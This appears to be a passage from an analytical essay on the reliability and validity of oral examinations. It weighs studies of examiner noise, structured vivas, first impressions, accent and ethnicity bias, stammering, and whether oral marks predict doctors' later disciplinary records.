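The formula holds only if each added examination has independent errors. Working backwards from 0.69, it gives a reliability of 0.36 for one examiner with one case. Four cases should raise that to 0.69, but Swanson's figure was only 0.45 when the same examiner handled all four. An examiner who comes to dislike a candidate on the first case can carry that bias through the other three.

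Swanson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much noise comes from each source, assuming they describe comparable examinations. If the real differences between candidates have a variance of 1, the noise that stays with the examiner from case to case has a variance of about 1.03, and the noise that changes with the case about 0.77. Adding cases reduces only the second kind, so even with unlimited cases, a lone examiner's reliability could not exceed 1 ÷ 2.03, or about 0.49. A teacher who doubts her verdict would therefore gain more from bringing in a colleague than from asking more questions.

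### What structure achieves

The studies mostly suggest that setting the questions and marking criteria in advance reduces the noise from examiners. Davis and Karunathilake report that five standard questions raised the reliability of the Israeli students' oral to 0.64. An oral for Canadian surgical trainees, with specified answers and a marking scheme, had a reliability of 0.75.

The best figures they cite come from the oral that British general practitioners took to join their Royal College. Wass and colleagues (2003) estimated a reliability of 0.7 for one 20-minute oral and 0.9 for four, each with a different examiner. These figures also fit the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives 0.90 for four orals if one has a reliability of 0.7. They concern the pass-or-fail decision, so they are not strictly comparable with Swanson's, but 0.7 from 20 minutes is far better than the figure for the osteopathy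 viva. However, this was a national examination designed for high stakes, and few university courses could match it.

Two reviews have tried to sum up the field. Abuzied and Nabag (2023), in *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool*, found 24 studies and concluded that structured vivas were more reliable than traditional ones. Their meta-analysis pooled only the share of students who found the format acceptable (about 80 per cent), because too few studies had calculated reliability for them to combine the results. Their conclusion about reliability therefore rests on a handful of separate studies. In one, alpha was 0.80 for a structured viva and 0.50 for a conventional one. In another, on anatomy examinations, reliability was 0.7 to 0.8 with a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 without it. Both differences are large and favour structure.

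*Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 102 studies from medicine and related professions. The median alpha for structured orals was 0.75, and values across the studies ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 and tended to improve when examiners had training or standard questions. An oral needed six to ten cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80, which fits Swanson's figures, which imply about eight.

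The median alpha of 0.75, like the 0.88 in the osteopathy study, mainly describes whether the parts of one examination agree with each other, rather than whether examiners do. Only 15 of the 102 studies reported agreement between examiners. About half the studies had small samples, and more than nine in ten had results that might not apply elsewhere, often because they came from a single institution.

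Torab-Miandoab and colleagues also say that examiner severity accounted for 84.1 per cent of the variance in scores, but not which study the figure comes from. Scores in such an examination would depend mostly on who the examiner was. In the osteopathy study, examiners and cases together accounted for only 18 per cent of the variance, so the larger figure is best ignored until someone traces its source.

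Structure clearly helps in job interviews, but it has limits. Huffcutt and colleagues found that highly structured interviews were less reliable than expected when different interviewers conducted them separately. A fixed list of questions makes interviewers behave more alike, but a candidate can still perform worse on one day than on another.

### Orals and other formats

None of this shows that the spoken format itself is the problem. *Oral Exams* (Bax, 2014), a talk to European medical examiners, reproduced van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's (2005) comparison of different medical examinations given equal testing time.

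| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Short observed meetings with patients | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Videos of the candidate's clinical practice | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| One long case with a patient | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Circuit of short practical stations | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Oral examination | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The oral comes last after an hour, but not by much, and after two hours it has caught up with the circuit of practical stations, which many medical schools adopted because they wanted something more objective. At four hours both reach 0.82. (Bax's slide gives multiple choice 0.93 at four hours. Spearman-Brown predicts 0.87 there and 0.93 at eight, so the figure has probably slipped a column.)

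The oral's reliability figures of 0.69 and 0.82 match Swanson's results for four and eight cases, so this row probably uses Swanson's data. If so, the figures describe an oral with a new examiner every half hour, and an hour with one examiner would be less reliable.

Written papers have the same problem if someone has to judge the answers. Hartog and Rhodes took 15 school history scripts that had all originally received the same mark and sent them to 14 examiners, then to the same examiners again a year later. In 92 of the 210 cases, the examiner's second verdict of fail, pass or credit differed from the first.

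Most vivas are less reliable than other examinations partly because they are short. By the same formula, ten minutes of an oral has a reliability of about 0.14, and ten minutes of multiple choice only about 0.21. But lengthening a written paper takes a university little extra work, whereas examining 200 students orally for two hours each takes 400 hours.

### One ten-minute interview about one piece of work

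The interviews that universities are now introducing usually involve one examiner, one piece of work and four to twenty minutes. The closest equivalent measured in these studies is a single station of the osteopathy viva, which had a reliability of 0.18. Some of the error came from differences in how harshly examiners marked, which don't matter if one teacher sees the whole class and only compares students with each other. Excluding those differences raises the reliability to about 0.28. Swanson's figure for a single case with a single examiner is slightly higher, at 0.36.

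Suppose two teachers separately interview the same 100 students and each flags the 20 who did worst. With a reliability of 0.36, about seven students will be on both lists if the marks follow the usual bell curve. Drawing names at random would put four on both. With a reliability of 0.80 it would be about 13, which still leaves each teacher with about seven names that the other didn't flag. Turning marks into verdicts tends to lower reliability, because it treats a student just below the line like one far below it. When Turnbull and colleagues collapsed the Canadian scores into pass, borderline and fail, reliability fell further.

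These concerns are weaker when an oral exam checks a single piece of work. A medical board samples many cases because it wants to know how a doctor will handle future patients. A teacher checking an essay on the causes of the First World War wants to know whether the student understands that essay, so it doesn't matter if the student would have struggled with questions on the Russian Revolution.

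G theory supports the reply. Bloch and Norman give the example of an examination that always uses the ten most common clinical situations. Its results show only that candidates can handle those ten, but an examiner who wants to know only that has no need to sample others. A student's special strength on the chosen case then counts as signal instead of noise. On Swanson's figures, the signal grows from 1 to as much as 1.77 while the examiner's noise stays at 1.03, so the reliability of one interview rises from 0.36 to at most 0.63. The true figure would be lower, since part of the added 0.77 is random error within a case. The figures also come from medical role-plays in the 1980s, so they are only a rough guide to how much a narrower question helps.

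Even for a single essay, an examiner can only sample what the student knows. There is time for perhaps five questions, and a student may stumble on the one about page four but know the rest. Engineering students in Finland made scattered single mistakes about their own rainfall programs, which suggests that this is common. The verdict should also be limited to that essay, because a teacher who claims that the student can't do history needs evidence from other topics.

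Reliability also depends on how much the people being examined differ, and this too favors the short interview. The osteopathy students were all volunteers from the last years of the same program. A class in which some students know their essays thoroughly and others have barely read theirs varies much more, so the same amount of noise lowers reliability less. If the students' real understanding were spread twice as widely as in Swanson's group, the single-case figure would rise from 0.36 to 0.69. Ten minutes may well be enough to distinguish a student who has never opened the file from one who spent a month on it. It is much less likely to be enough for students in the middle, for example to distinguish one who wrote the essay and half remembers it from one who spent an evening studying a chatbot's version.

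For those students, a second examiner helps more than a longer interview. On the same optimistic assumptions, two separate interviews about the essay with different examiners would raise reliability from 0.63 to about 0.77. Asking a colleague to listen to the recording takes less work and will catch an examiner who misjudged the answers. But the colleague hears the same nervous student answer the same five questions, and can't tell how she would have answered other questions.

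## Construct validity: what an oral mark measures

Even if repeated oral exams always gave a student the same mark, that mark would need interpreting. A high mark might mean that the student understands her statistics project, that she learned the right phrases the night before, or that she speaks well under pressure.

### From answers to a decision

Textbooks used to divide validity into three kinds. A test had content validity if its questions covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores agreed with some other measure, and construct validity if its scores reflected the quality it was meant to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called this division fragmented and incomplete because it treated the three kinds as interchangeable and left out what happens to people when somebody acts on their scores. He argued for a single kind, construct validity,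 to which all the other evidence contributes. Shepard (2016) stresses that researchers should evaluate a test for particular uses, so evidence that an oral exam identifies good surgeons doesn't automatically support using one to check essays.

Michael Kane, another measurement researcher, made the idea practical by treating validity as an argument whose steps can each fail. Suppose a student explains why her project reports a median. The examiner moves from her answer to a score by giving her eight out of ten, then from the score to the construct by taking the eight as a sign that she understands the whole analysis. Finally, the university moves from the construct to a decision by accepting the project as earned. The first step fails if the examiner was rewarding her confidence, the second if she had memorized the explanation, and the third if she understands the project but her brother wrote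 it.

People often skip the third step. Joughin (2010), in *A short guide to oral assessment*, gives seven reasons for examining orally, and claims in the last heading that an oral "guarantees the work is the student's own". The explanation under that heading is only that questioning makes plagiarism less likely. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, because an oral could guarantee authorship only if nobody but the author could understand the work.

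Measurement researchers name two general ways a score can misrepresent its construct. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out something important. If the examiner only asks a student to define her terms, for example, the viva doesn't test whether she can apply them. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ because of something the test is not supposed to measure, such as accent. An oral can easily have both faults if the examiner asks shallow questions and rewards smooth answers.

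To read a good oral mark as understanding, an examiner has to accept at least four premises:

1. The questions required the student to explain, apply, vary or correct the work, and she couldn't have prepared the answers in advance.
2. The examiner marked what she said, not how she said it.
3. The few questions asked are a fair sample of those there was no time for.
4. The answers were her own.

Reading a bad mark as a lack of understanding also assumes that nothing stopped the student from showing what they understood. A fault in the examination can therefore make one kind of mark less informative than the other. If the questions are easy to rehearse, a pass is weak evidence of understanding, but a student who fails anyway probably understood little. An intimidating examiner can cause students who understand the material to fail, so a pass is, if anything, more impressive.

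### What examiners ask

Supporters of the oral rely most on the first premise, because an examiner, unlike a written paper, can probe an answer. But examiners may not do so, and researchers have checked whether they do by looking at the questions they asked.

The usual method is to sort questions by the kind of thinking they seem to need, from recalling a fact at the bottom of the scale to solving a new problem near the top. "What are the side effects of this drug?" requires recall. "This patient has got worse since starting the drug, so what would you do?" requires problem-solving, at least for a candidate who hasn't met the case before.

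According to Davis and Karunathilake, three studies (Evans and colleagues, 1966; McGuire, 1966; Jayawickramarajah, 1985) found that oral examiners mostly asked recall questions. McGuire examined the questions put to candidates for American specialty boards. She concluded that the orals measured how well a doctor could recall "isolated fragments of knowledge rapidly and under stress", and that candidates rarely cited evidence for their answers. In 1967 Colton and Peterson analysed the oral scores of students at Harvard Medical School and couldn't show that the examination validly and reliably assessed problem-solving or decision-making. Davis and Karunathilake fairly point out that failing to prove an advantage doesn't show there is none.

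These studies are old, and they all concern medicine, where there are many facts to ask about. Sorting questions is also an imperfect way to find out how candidates think, because a candidate can answer a clever question from memory if a tutor set the same one last week, and may have to work out the answer to a simple question if she has forgotten it. Critics of medical certification made the same complaint about recall in essays and multiple-choice papers, so the weakness wasn't peculiar to orals. *Investigations on the Relation Between Oral Exams and Higher Taxonomy Levels* (2018), a literature review, found that earlier work had reached different and sometimes opposite conclusions about whether orals test more than memory.

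Still, the early findings are hard to dismiss, because the same thing happened decades later in an oral designed to test decisions. British general practitioners joining their Royal College had to discuss dilemmas from practice, and transcripts show how the questioning drifted. One examiner began by asking whether a doctor may treat his own indigestion. After the candidate answered sensibly, the examiner added that the doctor was a partner in the practice who had been seen swallowing a free sample. The examiner then said that a blood test had arrived in the partner's name, and later that the partner had no doctor of his own, was supplying himself with antidepressants and refused to cooperate.

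The candidate suggested something at nearly every turn, such as asking after the partner's health, encouraging him to register with a doctor and getting help from a colleague. But the examiner never asked why one option was better than another, so the candidate showed that they could think of options, which is only the start of making a decision. Most of the examiners did much the same. They made a case harder by adding new facts, which kept making the candidate's previous answer irrelevant before anyone had asked them to defend it.

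A few examiners did better by staying with one dilemma. One asked what a doctor might do when a patient makes a racist remark about a partner, then asked for the strengths and weaknesses of each option, why the candidate's choice was best, and what it would mean for the practice. These follow-up questions required the candidate to give the examiner reasons for the choice.

Wass and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.9 for this same oral with four examiners. So examiners may have agreed very well about how well candidates listed options, which is narrower than what the College wanted to know.

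Better questioning seems to be teachable. Davis and Karunathilake call training crucial for testing clinical judgement, and cite work by Des Marchais and Jean (1993) on how training affects the use of open-ended, higher-level questions in certification orals. When ten of the general practitioners' examiners saw the analysis of their own transcripts, they broadly agreed with it. One reported learning to stop complicating the scenario and concentrate on how the candidate was deciding. This is a good intention and doesn't show that questioning improved, but it suggests these examiners had slipped into testing options without noticing.

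University teachers checking coursework could make the same mistake. A teacher who asks which sources a student used, then which others she considered, then who else has written on the topic, is only asking her to add to a list. Asking what would have to be true for the student's conclusion to be wrong keeps her on one point and makes her reason about it.

### Correlations with written and practical examinations

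Comparing oral marks with marks from other examinations can also help show what an oral measures. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues' review of 102 studies reports correlations from 0.10 to 0.74. Their abstract mentions only comparisons with circuits of practical stations, but their results section also includes written papers. They call these correlations modest and conclude that orals assess distinct skills, such as clinical reasoning and communication.

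The conclusion doesn't follow, or not without more work. Two examinations can correlate weakly because they measure different qualities, but also because one of them measures the same quality badly. Random error in either set of marks pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904:

correlation between the underlying qualities = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

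Suppose that oral and written marks correlate at 0.40, and that the oral has a reliability of 0.50 and the written paper 0.80. Even if both tests measured exactly the same quality, their marks would be expected to correlate at only about 0.63, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing the observed 0.40 by this figure also gives about 0.63, which is the correlation between the qualities behind the marks and is well above the correlation between the marks themselves.

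In the Canadian internal medicine orals, candidates' morning and afternoon results correlated at only 0.30 to 0.47. An oral that correlates at 0.40 with a written paper may therefore agree with that paper about as well as one sitting of the oral agrees with another.

The correction also depends on using the right reliability. In the osteopathy viva, reliability was 0.88 across the eleven questions but only about 0.53 across examiners and cases. If that viva correlated at 0.40 with a written paper of reliability 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.48 using the 0.88 figure and 0.61 using the 0.53 figure. A researcher who used the higher reliability would make the oral look more distinct from the written paper than it was.

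Small samples add a lot of uncertainty. With 50 candidates, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one from about 0.14 to 0.61. Applying the correction above to that range gives roughly 0.22 to 0.97, so the two examinations could be measuring nearly unrelated qualities or nearly the same one. The smaller studies in the review often had fewer than 50 participants.

Correlations also shrink when candidates are much alike. In a doctoral dissertation, Lindenfeld found higher correlations between multiple-choice tests and an oral simulation of a clinical case than earlier researchers had. Lindenfeld attributed the difference partly to a more varied group of candidates and partly to the reliability of the scores. The multiple-choice questions also concentrated on relevant clinical knowledge. Lindenfeld still found some evidence that the two formats measured different competencies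 in some areas.

Marks from two exam formats can also correlate weakly when neither format involves speech. Norcini (1985) cites correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 between multiple-choice papers and patient management problems, in which candidates work through a simulated case on paper. Studies gave inconsistent results on whether the simulations measured problem-solving as well as knowledge, as many people had assumed. Candidates wrote their answers in both formats, yet the correlations fell in the middle of the range that the 2026 review reports for orals.

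Researchers have also been inconsistent about which result would count in the oral's favour. Anastakis and colleagues (1991) found that a structured oral for surgical trainees correlated significantly with their written and practical examinations, and took this as a sign that it was useful for assessing knowledge and problem-solving. Schwiebert, Davis and Jacocks (1992), in *Reproducibility of Oral Exam Grades and Correlation with Other Measures of Performance*, likewise emphasized a comparatively strong correlation between medical students' oral results and their grade averages. By contrast, *A format for scripted clinical oral examinations* (1993) recommended a scripted oral because it appeared to assess an aspect of clinical skill that existing examinations missed. Each reading can be reasonable in its own case, but if researchers treat a high correlation as evidence that the oral works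 and a low one as evidence that it adds something new, no correlation could count against it.

The claim that the oral measures a distinct skill partly survives the correction. An underlying correlation of 0.63 means that the two qualities share about 40 per cent of their variance, so much of what the oral measures could be something else. The formula does not identify that other quality, which could be reasoning or composure.

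Factor analysis can help show what an oral measures by finding groups of marks that rise and fall together across students and inferring a smaller number of qualities that might explain them. Using it on assessments in undergraduate psychiatry, McFarlane and colleagues (1989) concluded that the oral measured students' capacity to formulate ideas and their communication skills, as Davis and Karunathilake report. Zelenock and colleagues (1985) used regression, a related technique, and concluded that orals could measure problem-solving among medical students. Both results support the oral's defenders. However, researchers name a factor only after finding it, and one of the two qualities McFarlane and colleagues identified was communication. A future psychiatrist needs that skill, but it may have little to do with whether a student understands her statistics project.

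A stronger test would measure reasoning and fluency separately, each in speech and in writing. If the oral reasoning mark reflects reasoning, it should correlate more closely with the written reasoning mark than with the fluency mark from the same oral exam. A closer correlation with fluency would mean that the examiner was mostly marking delivery.

### Whether oral marks predict later conduct

The best evidence that an oral measures something a written paper misses comes from American anesthesiologists. To become certified, they must pass a written examination, which mainly tests knowledge, and then an oral in which they describe how they would manage patients. The oral is supposed to test judgement, adaptability, and clear explanation.

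Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations*, followed 49,278 doctors who began anesthesiology training between 1971 and 2011. They matched the doctors' examination results to disciplinary actions by state medical boards, such as the loss or restriction of a medical license. The boards had disciplined 2,142 of the doctors by May 2014.

The 28,300 doctors who passed both examinations at the first attempt had the lowest risk. After adjusting for sex and for whether a doctor had trained abroad, the researchers found that the 3,036 who passed neither had 3.60 times that risk at any given point in their careers, and the 1,842 who passed only the written examination had 3.51 times. Passing the written examination alone therefore made no detectable difference compared with passing neither. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the oral assesses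 qualities important to a doctor's performance that a written examination doesn't fully capture.

This is much better evidence than a correlation between two examinations, because patients and regulators care about the outcome. But the large difference is between doctors who eventually passed and doctors who never did. Most doctors who fail an oral can try again, and those who passed both examinations after several attempts at one or both had only modestly higher risk, between 1.19 and 1.59 times that of first-time passers. In a smaller analysis that also accounted for reports from the doctors' training, the increase for those who had needed several attempts at only the oral could have been due to chance. There are also other ways to explain the higher risk among doctors who never passed. Some may have given up because their lives or careers were already going wrong, and lacking certification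 may have pushed them into worse jobs, where trouble was more likely.

Substance use was the most common reason for disciplinary action, which makes a direct link with clinical reasoning seem less likely. But when Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis without those cases, the effects of the examination results were similar. They acknowledge that they can't tell which of the qualities tested in the oral was related to the disciplinary actions. The American Board of Anesthesiology, which runs the examination, paid for the study, and several of the researchers were its staff or directors.

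A Canadian study suggests what the missing quality may be. Doctors in Ontario and Quebec took a written paper and a practical examination that gave separate marks for communication, gathering information and problem-solving. Of the practical marks, only communication was associated with later complaints from patients, and the association remained after the researchers allowed for written scores. Practical stations differ from orals, and complaints from disciplinary actions, but if the anesthesiologists' oral worked similarly, some of its predictive value came from a skill that a teacher checking coursework would want to ignore. Other research gives more support to the wider claim. Anesthesiology trainees' ratings for clinical performance during training were associated with their oral scores even after researchers allowed for their written scores.

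The results for other specialties are harder to attribute to the oral. *Association Between American Board of Surgery Initial Certification and Risk* (2020) reports that, among 44,290 surgeons who tried to become certified, those who failed had 2.49 severe license actions per 1,000 person-years, compared with 0.77 for those who succeeded. Surgeons also take a written examination and then an oral. Those who got further through the sequence had fewer actions, which fits the anesthesiologists' results, but the comparison between certified and uncertified surgeons does not separate the two examinations.

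In Britain, *Is success in postgraduate examinations associated with family practitioners' attitudes* (2005) examined whether passing the general practitioners' examination was linked to doctors' attitudes and to patients' views of their consultations. It detected no advantage in quality among doctors who had passed. The oral was only one part of the examination, so this is weak evidence against the oral itself. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues also mention studies in which oral marks did not predict who would pass a later board examination. *Psychometrics of oral examinations for psychology licensure* (Novy, Swank and Kopel, 1996) found little published evidence that licensing orals were effective or fair, although several jurisdictions had the power to use them.

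All these studies test whether an oral can identify people who will do well or badly over a career. A university checking an essay is judging work the student has already done, so evidence that orals predict careers would reassure it only slightly. The equivalent evidence for its purpose would be a study in which researchers knew beforehand which students understood their essays and then looked at the students' viva marks.

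### How the design changes what the mark measures

Oral examinations, like written ones, vary too much for a single account of what they measure. In 1998 Joughin proposed six dimensions along which oral assessments differ, and the choice made on each affects what a mark can mean.

| Dimension | Choices | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Knowledge, problem-solving, dealing with people, personal qualities | Decides what the examination is trying to measure |
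| Interaction | A prepared talk or a dialogue | Follow-up questions make rehearsed answers less useful |
| Authenticity | Questions in an exam room or a task from working life | A realistic task may also test skills such as calming a client |
| Structure | Fixed questions or an open conversation | Open questioning can pursue reasons, but candidates may get very different tests |
| Examiners | Teachers, other students or the student being assessed | Changes whose idea of a good answer counts |
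| Orality | Speech alone or speech about a written piece of work | Having the work on the table reduces the demand on memory |

The dimensions are useful because people tend to change several at once and then credit the result to "the oral". Replacing an essay with a talk, for example, makes the assessment spoken but not necessarily more probing, because most of the gain from an oral comes from dialogue. Joughin doesn't count a presentation as truly oral if the student simply reads a paper aloud. A student could read out a chatbot's essay without revealing whether she understood it.

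In group work, a small change in interaction can change the construct being measured. Joughin describes an events management course at Leeds Metropolitan University in which students worked in threes to plan an event. Examiners asked each student different questions, and the other two couldn't help. A shared presentation would have shown what the group could do with its best speaker presenting. The individual questions gave all three students a reason to understand the whole plan, including the parts the others had drawn up.

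Examiners leave the content of an oral assessment vague more often than any other design choice, and the criteria on the mark sheet may end up determining what is assessed. Joughin gives the example of a 20-minute viva for final-year marketing students at the University of Western Sydney. A teacher and an industry consultant ask each student four questions about applying what they have learned to a scenario. They mark the student on twelve criteria, including knowledge and the application of theory, but also conciseness, clarity, communication skills, appearance, confidence, body language and professional manner.

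This list may be sensible for a course that prepares people to pitch to clients, because confidence is then part of the construct. If the same university used the total to decide whether a student understood her marketing report, at least four of the twelve criteria would add construct-irrelevant variance, and a well-dressed, self-assured student could make up for quite a few weak answers. The examiners could fix this without changing the conversation by recording the marks for content separately and using only those to judge her understanding.

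## Errors of judgement in examiners and interviewers

A separate column for content on the mark sheet helps only if the examiner can judge content separately. A student's accent, hesitations and clothes can affect how the examiner judges her reasons, and the examiner may also supply part of an answer without noticing. Some of these influences mostly cause false passes and others false fails.

### Voice, dress and confidence

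Researchers can separate delivery from content by giving actors a script. In *A surgery oral examination*, Burchard and colleagues (1995) had eight actors memorize transcripts of real oral examinations. They filmed the actors with a single examiner, varying their verbal style, dress, gender and the content of their answers, and 140 American and Canadian surgeons marked the films. Verbal style, dress and content all influenced the scores. The surgeons' age, years in practice and experience of examining made no significant difference to the scores, so experience did not obviously protect them from being influenced by style and dress.

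Rowland-Morin and colleagues reported in 1991 that surgery students' communication influenced their oral marks. When a surgical journal cited that result, two of the researchers, Rowland-Morin and Coe, wrote in to qualify it. In *Comparative Evaluation of Educational Methods in Surgical Resident Education* (1995), they explained that their later and much more comprehensive study had found content to be the strongest influence on the overall score. Good delivery probably can't rescue a hopeless answer, but near the pass mark even a small bonus for it can change the result.

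The surgeons in the film study agreed 86 per cent of the time about good performances but only 67 per cent about poor ones. Burchard and colleagues concluded that a poor performance needs more than one examiner to confirm it. This matters for checks on coursework because an accusation starts from a poor performance, the kind examiners agree about least.

Appearance may matter less in other settings, or less now. Brown, Badger and colleagues (2022) report in *The influence of candidates’ physical attributes on patient ratings in simulated assessments* that, in their earlier work, clinical examiners did not give lower scores to candidates with a tattoo, unnaturally coloured hair or a regional accent.

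Confidence is hard to separate from content, because students who know the material have good reason to be confident. According to Davis and Karunathilake, Holloway and colleagues found in 1967 and 1968 that viva marks correlated with personality scores. But the correlation alone doesn't show whether examiners rewarded certain personality traits or students with those traits gave better answers.

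Thomas and colleagues (1992) filmed 40 New Zealand medical students taking an oral exam in psychiatry. Six psychiatrists with experience of examining marked the transcripts first and the films later. Transcripts leave out voice and posture, so comparing the two sets of marks gives some idea of how delivery affects them. More confident students got higher oral marks, and among the men, more anxious students got lower ones. According to Bax, the study showed that spoken content was not the main determinant of the outcome.

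That is a strong conclusion to draw from 40 students and six psychiatrists who agreed poorly with each other. Noise in the marks could by itself weaken the measured link between content and marks, making content look unimportant. The result also fits poorly with Rowland-Morin and Coe's larger study. It is reasonable to believe that confidence raises marks, but not that it matters more than the quality of the answer.

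Examiners may reward confidence because they take it as evidence of knowledge. In *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability*, assessors described what they were thinking as they judged students' performances. They counted a confident manner and professional dress as strengths, and took a reasonably quick answer to mean that the student "knows it". Speed is a particularly bad sign of whether a student earned her performance, because someone who rehearsed a chatbot's explanation the night before may answer faster than someone who wrote her essay months earlier and has to reconstruct her reasons.

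Confidence in this setting also depends on practice. Wright and Ji warn that universities which reward it without teaching it risk "mistaking prior opportunity for ability". The evidence that practice raises marks is thin. *The first OSCE*, a study of medical students in Sheffield taking a circuit of practical stations, found no correlation between their overall experience of performing in public and their results. Students with a lot of experience of public speaking did better at some stations than those with little, but this result came from comparing the extremes of one group of activities, and researchers who make enough comparisons will usually find a difference by chance.

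### First impressions

An overall impression of a person can influence judgements about particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. An examiner may hear a vague second answer as subtle if the first was brilliant, but as a sign of ignorance if the first was bad. In 1996, M. H. Brown, Regehr and Reznick studied how early performance affects examiners' marking in oral exams, and more recent experiments have looked at how much examiners decide in the first minute.

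In *The Influence of First Impressions on Subsequent Ratings within an OSCE Station*, Wood, Chan and colleagues (2017) showed 23 physicians six films of trainees taking a patient's history. The physicians rated each trainee after 60 seconds and again at the end. The early rating significantly predicted the final one for three of the six trainees, and correlations across all six ranged from 0.05 to 0.56. Physicians who felt sure of their first impression were no less likely to change it.

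The effect was clearer in real admissions interviews at a Hamburg medical school. In *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* (Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe, 2022), raters judged 196 applicants within 30 seconds of their entering the room, before the five-minute task began. The raters had seen little more than how each applicant walked in, said hello and sat down. Averaged over the eight tasks, these first impressions correlated at 0.49 with the applicants' performance ratings.

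A first impression can also be right. In Hamburg, first impressions weakly predicted how well students communicated in examinations 18 months later, and the full ratings added nothing to that prediction. Klusmann and colleagues distinguish a valid halo, where the overall impression is informative about the specific quality, from an invalid one, where it is not. Their interviews tested social competence, and the way people greet a stranger is some evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of whether they understand their own statistics project.

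Other research they review supports this caution. In one study, people looking at photographs of university students expected the more attractive ones to be more intelligent and do better academically, but attractiveness did not correlate with the students' academic performance. In another, people with narcissistic personalities made especially good first impressions in short films, even with the sound off. An examiner is therefore likely to overrate a charming student who hasn't read her essay and underrate a shy one who wrote all of hers.

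Examiners also compare each student with the previous one. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing clinical skills, gives the example of a marginal student who looks better after a poor one than after an excellent one. Researchers haven't found this contrast effect in every examination, but it can raise or lower a mark depending on the order in which students are examined.

### Accent, ethnicity and the unwritten rules of talk

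In the 1990s some doctors who had failed the British general practitioners' examination suspected racial discrimination. A 1995 study found no problem with the success rate of British Asian doctors, but Asian doctors trained abroad did worse than other groups. It also found that ethnic minority candidates trained overseas did worse even among those who reached the oral. In *Oral examinations*, Roberts, Sarangi and colleagues (2000) looked for an explanation in the conversations during the oral, using discourse analysis, which studies details of talk such as intonation, sentence structure and who speaks when.

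They argued that the oral required candidates to switch between several ways of talking without being told when. Suppose an examiner asks what a doctor would do about a patient who refuses treatment. The examiner might want a personal reaction, a clinical decision or a detached discussion of principles. Candidates who trained in Britain are more likely to recognize which one is wanted. A candidate who guesses wrong can sound naive or evasive even though she knows just as much medicine. This produces false fails, and it can happen even when the examiner has no prejudice.

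Yeates, Woolf and colleagues (2017) later tested for prejudice directly in *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias*. They wrote three scripts in which a medical student talks to a patient newly diagnosed with diabetes. In one, the student has good factual knowledge but communicates poorly, which fits a stereotype that some British medical teachers hold of Asian students. A white actor and a British Asian actor each performed every script, and the researchers randomly assigned examiners to see one version or the other.

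After marking, the examiners had to tell real words from made-up ones as fast as they could. They recognized words associated with South Asian stereotypes in 716 milliseconds on average and neutral words in 769, which the researchers took as a sign that the stereotype was active. Even so, the student's ethnicity had no detectable effect on scores, written feedback or what the examiners remembered. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.35 on a seven-point scale, so they could have missed a smaller bias.

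Kozato, Patel and Shikino (2020), in *A randomised controlled pilot trial of the influence of non-native English accents*, had one actor play the same student with and without an Indian accent. The average score was 41.6 in both cases, on a checklist scored from 21 to 63. However, only 32 examiners finished the study, and the researchers calculated that they needed 148 for a good chance of detecting a moderate effect. A rough estimate from the spread of the scores suggests the trial could have missed an accent penalty of nearly three points.

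People without an examiner's training may be less careful. *Does candidate race influence simulated patient ratings in standardised assessments* reports signs of bias in ratings by people who play patients in examinations. The researchers reviewed the films of failing and borderline candidates and found no difference in performance that would explain the ratings.

The examiners in these experiments watched a scripted film, so they never asked a question, misunderstood an answer or decided whether to offer a second chance. The mechanism that Roberts and colleagues described operates in that exchange between examiner and candidate. The experiments therefore couldn't show it, and this gap matters a lot for orals.

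Results from real examinations fit their account fairly well. *Performance of ethnic minority versus White doctors in the MRCGP assessment 2016–2021* (Siriwardena, Botan and colleagues, 2023) followed 3,429 doctors training as general practitioners. By then the College had replaced the oral with 13 simulated consultations, which 80 per cent of white doctors and 66 per cent of ethnic minority doctors passed at the first attempt. After the researchers allowed for sex, disability, country of training and scores on an earlier selection test, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Their estimate is imprecise, though. If a white doctor had a 92 per cent chance of eventually passing, the results are compatible with a similar ethnic minority doctor having a chance anywhere from about 83 per cent to slightly above 92 per cent.

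Training abroad would still lower the same doctor's chance from 92 to about 76 per cent, but it made no detectable difference on the computer-marked knowledge test after the same adjustments. White doctors who had trained abroad also did worse in the consultations, which suggests that the cause was language, familiarity with British practice or both, rather than skin colour. Several of the researchers worked for the College that runs the examination.

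Examiners may not know which kinds of talk they are rewarding. Hawthorne, Roberts and Atkins (2017), in *Sociolinguistic factors affecting performance in the Clinical Skills Assessment of the MRCGP*, analysed films of 198 candidates in the same consultations and compared the results with examiners' discussions. Examiners associated stock phrases with weak candidates, but successful candidates used them more. If examiners can be wrong about this, telling them to ignore a candidate's style may not achieve much.

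### Students who stammer

A stammer can stop a person from speaking for several seconds in the middle of a word she knows. Hurst (2026) argues in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* that the return of the viva will penalize students who stammer, as roughly one per cent of adults do, because mark schemes often reward "confident delivery" and a "prompt and concise response". An examiner looking for unearned work can mistake a silent block for ignorance or for a wait for help from a hidden screen, and the resulting error is almost always to fail a student who should have passed.

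Hurst's article is an argument and doesn't measure how many marks these students lose. Some indirect evidence suggests that live performance is harder on people with disabilities. In the study by Siriwardena and colleagues, doctors who declared a disability, mostly a specific learning difficulty such as dyslexia, were significantly less likely to pass the simulated consultations, but not significantly less likely to pass the computer-marked knowledge test. Those disabilities are quite different from a stammer, so the comparison only suggests that the format matters.

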